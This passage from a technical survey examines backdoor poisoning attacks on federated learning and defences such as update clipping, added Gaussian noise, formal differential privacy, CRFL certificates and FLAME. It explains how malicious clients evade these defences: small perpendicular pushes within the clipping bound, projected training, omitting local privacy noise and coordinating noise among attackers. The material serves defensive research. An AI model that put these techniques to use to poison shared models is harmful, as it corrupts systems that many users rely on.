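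Özfatura and colleagues found a way around the combination. The attacker can work out v from the last change in the global model and the learning rate. It then sends an update close to v, with a small push at right angles to the general direction of training. If the push is shorter than τ, the server doesn't clip it. The push also becomes part of the next reference point, so the server then measures updates from a point the attacker has already shifted.

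Momentum can help this attack. It makes the reference direction change slowly, so pushes at right angles to it also stay aligned from round to round. In one test on CIFAR-10 with β = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, malicious updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to the reference, compared with 0.2 for the combined honest update, so a check on direction would have been more likely to flag the honest clients. The attack lowered test accuracy by up to 33%, but it assumes the attacker knows the honest clients' gradients. Özfatura and colleagues propose clipping groups of clients one after another, each around a reference that depends on the groups before it, so that the attacker can't predict v.

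Memory also requires the same identifiable clients to keep taking part. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound applies to every method if different clients can be malicious in each round, and suggest that participants register in advance. That is practical for banks that all take part in every round. In a network of ten million phones, if the server selected 100 to 1,000 per round, it would select each phone about once every 10,000 to 100,000 rounds. Most phones would take part at most once before the model converged, so they would have no past gradients to average.

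## Whether added noise stops backdoors that respect the bound

Honest training may erase malicious pushes too slowly, so a server can also try to drown them in random noise. It clips and averages the updates as usual. It then draws a Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ for every parameter and adds these numbers to the new global model:

w_new = w + η · (average of the clipped updates) + noise

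With weak differential privacy, which Sun and colleagues tested in 2019, the server picks a small σ that works in experiments. Under formal differential privacy, the server instead calculates σ from the clipping bound, which gives a provable limit on how much any one client can influence the trained model.

### How much noise lies in the attacker's direction

The noise can be much longer than the attacker's push and still barely interfere with it. Take a model with 4 million parameters and σ = 0.005. The noise vector has a length of about

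0.005 × √4,000,000 = 10

With M = 2 and one malicious client among ten, the malicious push has a length of at most 0.2, a fiftieth of the noise's total length. But the noise is spread over 4 million perpendicular directions, so its standard deviation along any single direction fixed in advance is 0.005. A push of length 0.2 is 40 times the standard deviation of the noise along the same direction.

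Repetition helps the attacker further. If honest training doesn't undo any of the attacker's pushes, T identical pushes add up to 0.2 × T. The noise in that direction changes sign at random from round to round, so it adds up to only about 0.005 × √T. After 100 rounds, the pushes total 20 and the noise about 0.05, a ratio of 400.

For the noise to match a single push along that push's direction, the server would need σ = 0.2. The noise would then have a total length of 400, 200 times the longest update that clipping allows, and the model would probably be useless.

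Formal privacy requires noise of about this size. The standard method sets σ = s · M/m, where s is the noise multiplier. With s = 1, the noise in any one direction is as large as the largest push from one client.

Adding enough noise to mask one client's push is practical only with many clients per round. With M = 2 and m = 1,000, one client can push the model by 0.002, so σ = 0.002 is enough to match it. That noise has a total length of 4, less than half that of the weak noise above, yet it masks one client's push far better. A federation of ten hospitals would need much more noise for the same protection.

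### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison assumes that the backdoor depends only on how far the model has moved along a line, which may not hold for a neural network. If the backdoored models near w fill only a small region, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest, a random step of length 10 could move the global model out of that region while hardly changing its position along the attacker's line.

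Noise also disturbs every layer at once. Suppose a unit adds up 512 inputs of size 1, and each of its weights has noise of 0.005. Its output shifts by about 0.005 × √512 = 0.11. The next layer receives these shifted outputs and adds its own noise.

The noise damages both the main task and the backdoor. In the next round, honest clients train the noisy model on their own data, which repairs the main task but usually doesn't restore the backdoor. A moderate σ could therefore remove a backdoor that should survive according to the calculation. But an attacker who takes part again can repair the backdoor.

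### Experiments with small amounts of noise

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested added noise on a word prediction task with 1,000 clients per round, against an attacker who knew the clipping bound and scaled its updates to fit within it. The attack remained effective when at least 50 clients (5%) in a single round were malicious. If 0.01% of all clients were malicious, a round of this size would contain 0.1 malicious clients on average.

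The runs that varied the noise used a bound of 15 and covered only five of the ten backdoor sentences, because the other five needed longer updates than the bound allowed. The attack still reached 25% backdoor accuracy with noise of 0.1. Low bounds and heavy noise could make the attack ineffective, but they also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that their attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise.

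Sun and colleagues were more optimistic about added noise. On handwritten digits, a clipping bound of 5 didn't stop their projected attack, but adding noise weakened it without reducing main-task accuracy much. They give no method for choosing the bound or the amount of noise.

The amount of noise is also unclear. The paper's text gives a variance of 0.025, which means σ = 0.158, while the figure gives σ = 0.025. The table shows why this matters by comparing the largest push from one client with the noise in a single direction. It assumes that clients have equal weight, that the server adds the noise to the average, and that the 0.1 in the word-prediction test is a standard deviation.

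| Experiment | M | Clients per round | σ | One client's push (M/m) | Push divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, 2018 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Digits, 2019 (σ as in the text) | 5 | 30 | 0.158 | 0.167 | 1.1 |
| Digits, 2019 (σ as in the figure) | 5 | 30 | 0.025 | 0.167 | 6.7 |
| Edge-case photos, 2020 | 2 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.2 | 40 |

If the text is right, the digit experiment used about as much noise per round as formal privacy with s = 1, so the noise unsurprisingly helped. If the figure is right instead, the noise weakened a push almost seven times its size, which would suggest that the simple calculation leaves out something important.

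The word-prediction test used the most noise relative to how far one client can move the model. But 50 malicious clients can together move it by 0.75, which is 7.5 times the noise. This may be why the attack needed so many.

The 2020 experiments with edge-case backdoors used much less noise, and projected training with a tuned radius succeeded despite it. The noise in *DOPA* (σ = 0.0015, with a bound of 1.0) was even smaller relative to the attacker's update.

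More noise stopped the edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, but it also lowered accuracy overall and on ordinary planes. Accuracy on Southwest planes fell even more, although some honest clients held correctly labelled photos of them. Noise strong enough to hide the contributions of a few malicious clients also hides those of the few honest clients that have a rare kind of image.

### What formal privacy guarantees

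User-level differential privacy compares two training runs whose clients are the same except for one. Let E be any set of final models, for example all those with backdoor accuracy above 50%. The guarantee is that

Pr[final model is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr′[final model is in E] + δ

where Pr refers to one run and Pr′ to the other. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance such as 0.00001. The probabilities come from the noise and from the random selection of clients.

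Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this into a limit on malicious clients. If k clients are malicious, applying the guarantee k times gives

Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[same result with k honest clients instead] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Suppose ε = 1 and the final model would have the backdoor by chance in 1% of runs without malicious clients. If we ignore δ, two malicious clients can raise that probability to at most 0.074, and four can raise it to at most 0.55. With five, the formula gives 1.48, which is above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability of a backdoor. The attack may still fail.

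This bound has two advantages over the cap of zM/m. It covers all of training, since ε accounts for every round, so an attacker can't exceed it by accumulating pushes. It also holds for any strategy, including projected training and attacks not yet invented. The server clips the updates and adds the noise, so malicious clients can't opt out.

However, k counts every malicious client in the population. If 0.01% of ten million phones are malicious, k is 1,000, and keeping e^(kε) down to 7.4 requires ε = 0.002, far below the values in the experiments described here. A small federation may have only one or two malicious members, but it also has few clients per round, so it needs a lot of noise to reach even ε = 1. The guarantee is most useful when a very large population contains only a handful of attackers.

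It also depends on how often the unwanted result occurs without an attack. If the attacker has tuned a trigger that already fools a clean model half the time, doubling that rate makes the attack succeed every time.

### Certifying a number of malicious clients

Xie and colleagues derive two kinds of certificate from the guarantee. One concerns the model's loss on the backdoor task, which the attacker wants to reduce. Ignoring δ, k malicious clients can't bring the expected loss below e^(−kε) times its value without an attack. To cut it by a factor of τ, the attacker therefore needs at least

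k = ln(τ) / ε

clients. With ε = 0.5, a tenfold reduction requires at least 4.6 clients, so in practice five.

The other certificate concerns a single prediction. Let F_A be the average confidence in the most likely class over many possible training runs, and F_B the average confidence in the runner-up. At worst, k malicious clients multiply F_A by e^(−kε) and F_B by e^(kε). The order of the two classes can't change as long as

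k < ln(F_A / F_B) / (2ε)

For example, with F_A = 0.8, F_B = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.08, so the prediction is safe from two malicious clients. If the server adds much more noise to reach ε = 0.1, and this narrows the gap between the confidences to 0.4 and 0.3, the right-hand side falls to 1.44 and the prediction is safe from only one malicious client.

Xie and colleagues found both effects in experiments on images and tweets. More privacy always strengthened the certificate for the attacker's loss, but the certificate for predictions was strongest at a moderate level of privacy. The prediction certificate covered fewer malicious clients when honest clients' data differed more, because the model was less accurate. Two training methods with the same ε could give different certificates, for example if one clipped each layer separately and the other clipped the whole update.

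The prediction certificate is likely to be weakest for edge-case backdoors. A clean model is probably less confident about a rare photo than about a common one, and the certificate covers fewer malicious clients when the gap between F_A and F_B is smaller.

### CRFL

An earlier method, from Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, gives a certificate without formal privacy. It clips the global model itself instead of the updates, and works like this:

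1. The server averages the clients' updates and adds the average to the global model.
2. If the norm of the whole model exceeds a limit ρ, the server shrinks the model to that length.
3. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and starts the next round. In the last round it adds no noise at this step.
4. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model, 1,000 in the experiments. Each copy classifies an input, and the most common answer wins.

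If the vote is clear enough, a small change to the model can't reverse it. The certificate gives a radius for each test input, and the prediction stays the same as long as the attacker changed each poisoned training example by less than that radius, for instance by adding a faint enough pixel pattern.

When z identical malicious clients attack in the same round, the formula for the radius simplifies to

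radius = σ / (z · c · L) · √( −ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) / (2P) )

Here p_A is a lower limit on the winning class's share of the vote, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. The number c measures how strongly each malicious client attacks. It is the product of the client's weight in the average, boost factor, number of local training steps, learning rate and share of poisoned data in each batch. L measures how quickly the training gradients change when the data change, and P measures how much of the attack's effect remains after later rounds.

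With p_A = 0.7, p_B = 0.1 and P = 1, the radius is about 0.40 · σ / (z · c · L). Doubling the number of malicious clients or the boost factor halves the radius. Doubling the noise doubles it only if the vote remains equally clear.

In practice, later rounds add little to the radius, although in theory it grows without limit. Each round multiplies P by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, which is below 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When ρ/σ = 5, this factor is about 0.9999994, and 10,000 rounds enlarge the radius by only 0.3%. Even that ratio requires too much noise to be practical. For a linear digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, the norm of the noise would be almost 18 times that of the model. Xie and colleagues also observed that the radius hardly changes with more rounds once ρ/σ is above a certain level.

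Several assumptions limit the proof's use. The loss must be convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks, so the experiments used logistic regression on loan records and handwritten characters. The proof assumes that all malicious clients attack together in a single round and behave honestly afterwards, although Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to attacks at regular intervals. It also assumes that the attacker trains by ordinary gradient descent on poisoned data and then boosts the result, so it does not cover clients that project their models or construct updates in some other way.

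In the experiments, adding more noise increased the certified radii but lowered accuracy. Replacing the average with RFA, the rule based on a kind of median, allowed much larger radii because RFA gave the malicious clients very little weight.

Neural networks lose more accuracy from added noise. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against F3BA, a newer backdoor attack. Noise that stopped the attack in most rounds also reduced the model's main-task accuracy by nearly half.

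### Formal privacy in experiments

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared clipping, weak noise and formal differential privacy. They tested central privacy, where the server adds the noise, and local privacy, where each client adds noise during training. Equal values of ε don't mean equal protection in the two settings, because local privacy protects single training examples while central privacy protects everything a client contributes.

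The table shows the results on handwritten digits. A single white pixel triggered the backdoor, which made the model classify the image as "0". Training lasted 300 rounds, each with 24 clients, one of them malicious.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping, M = 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping, M = 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping, M = 5, with weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
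| Central privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Local privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |

In Naseri and colleagues' experiments, a clipping bound of 3 with no noise defended against the backdoor practically as well as central differential privacy at ε = 3, and main-task accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher. Tightening the bound was therefore the better choice for defending against this backdoor alone. The researchers conclude that formal differential privacy defends better than clipping or weak noise, which is true if the comparison is with a bound of 5.

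On CIFAR-10, where the backdoor made the model label red cars as cats, clipping at 10 reduced backdoor accuracy from 90% to 26%. Adding weak noise reduced it to 14%. Central differential privacy with ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8%, and main-task accuracy was 78%. At ε = 6, backdoor accuracy was 48%, higher than the 26% with clipping alone.

The attack was also fairly weak. The malicious client trained on poisoned data and sent back the result. Naseri and colleagues don't describe any step to keep the update within the bound. Projected training might have done better against every defence in the table.

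The word-prediction results seem to break the differential privacy guarantee. With central privacy at ε = 1.2, three backdoor sentences about London had accuracies of 40%, 39% and 50%. Ignoring δ, one malicious client should multiply the expected backdoor accuracy by at most e^1.2, or 3.3. For the guarantee to hold, a clean model would have to predict the attacker's word at least 12% of the time, which seems unlikely for sentences such as "people in London are aggressive".

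The attack schedule probably explains this. The ε calculation assumes that the server picks clients at random, so each of the 51,548 users rarely takes part, but the experiment put a malicious client in every round. Either it was always the same client, and its real ε was much higher than 1.2, or it was a different client each time, and k was 300 rather than 1. The guarantee therefore never applied to this attacker, and the 40% to 50% reflects only what the noise achieved in practice.

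More malicious clients weakened all the defences. Naseri and colleagues also ran the digit task with 100 clients that all took part in every round. With ten malicious clients, central differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced backdoor accuracy from 67% to 20% and main-task accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 50 malicious clients, clipping at a bound of 5 left backdoor accuracy at 47%. Weak noise lowered it only to 42% and reduced main-task accuracy by about seven points.

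### Attackers who know about the noise

An attacker who knows σ can't predict the random numbers the server will draw, but it can plan for their size. In 2025, Fenaux and colleagues tested such an attacker against FLAME, which clips updates and adds noise. The attacker knew each defence's rule and settings, and every honest update in the round. It defeated FLAME and 12 other defences with at most four malicious clients out of 20. When the server also fine-tuned the FLAME-trained model on clean data, none of the tested attacks succeeded.

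Under local differential privacy, each client adds its own noise, so a malicious client can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues found that this made the backdoor more accurate than with no defence. Honest clients still added noise, which presumably weakened their updates and gave the malicious ones more influence. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, main-task accuracy on digits also fell from about 96% to 76%.

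But a malicious update is easier to recognise without the noise. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off by combining local privacy with six defences that filter updates. The table shows backdoor accuracy on MNIST, with 30 clients per round.

| Malicious clients | Noise added, no filter | Noise left out, no filter | Noise added, FLAME | Noise left out, FLAME |
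|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.9% | 88.9% | 13.5% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 99.9% | 30.4% | 11.2% |
| 6 | 96.6% | 99.95% | 69.3% | 11.4% |

Privacy noise weakens a malicious update, so without a filter the attacker does better by leaving it out. When the server filters updates with FLAME, the attacker does better by adding the noise, because honest updates all carry it and a malicious update with the same noise looks much like them. When six clients were malicious, FLAME accepted 37% of the malicious updates with noise but only 2% of those without it.

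Li and colleagues then tested malicious clients that coordinate the noise they add. Each update looks as noisy as an honest one, but the noise barely weakens the backdoor once the server averages the updates. With only two malicious clients, backdoor accuracy under FLAME rose to 83.1%. Across four image and text datasets and all six filters, backdoor accuracy averaged 90.3%.

These tests favour the attacker in one respect, since 20% of clients were malicious by default. Coordination requires at least two malicious clients in the same round. If 0.01% of phones were malicious and the server picked 1,000 per round, that would happen about once in 200 rounds, and with 100 per round about once in 20,000. Li and colleagues chose a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 20) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to keep the models accurate, which may have worked against the attacker because it left less noise to conceal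 malicious updates.

The coordinated attack also relies on the clients supplying the noise. If the server adds it after averaging, malicious clients can't leave it out or make it cancel out. But clients must then trust the server to add the noise and, without secure aggregation, to see their individual updates. Li and colleagues also tested several countermeasures to the attack. Some partly worked, but each reduced accuracy or privacy.
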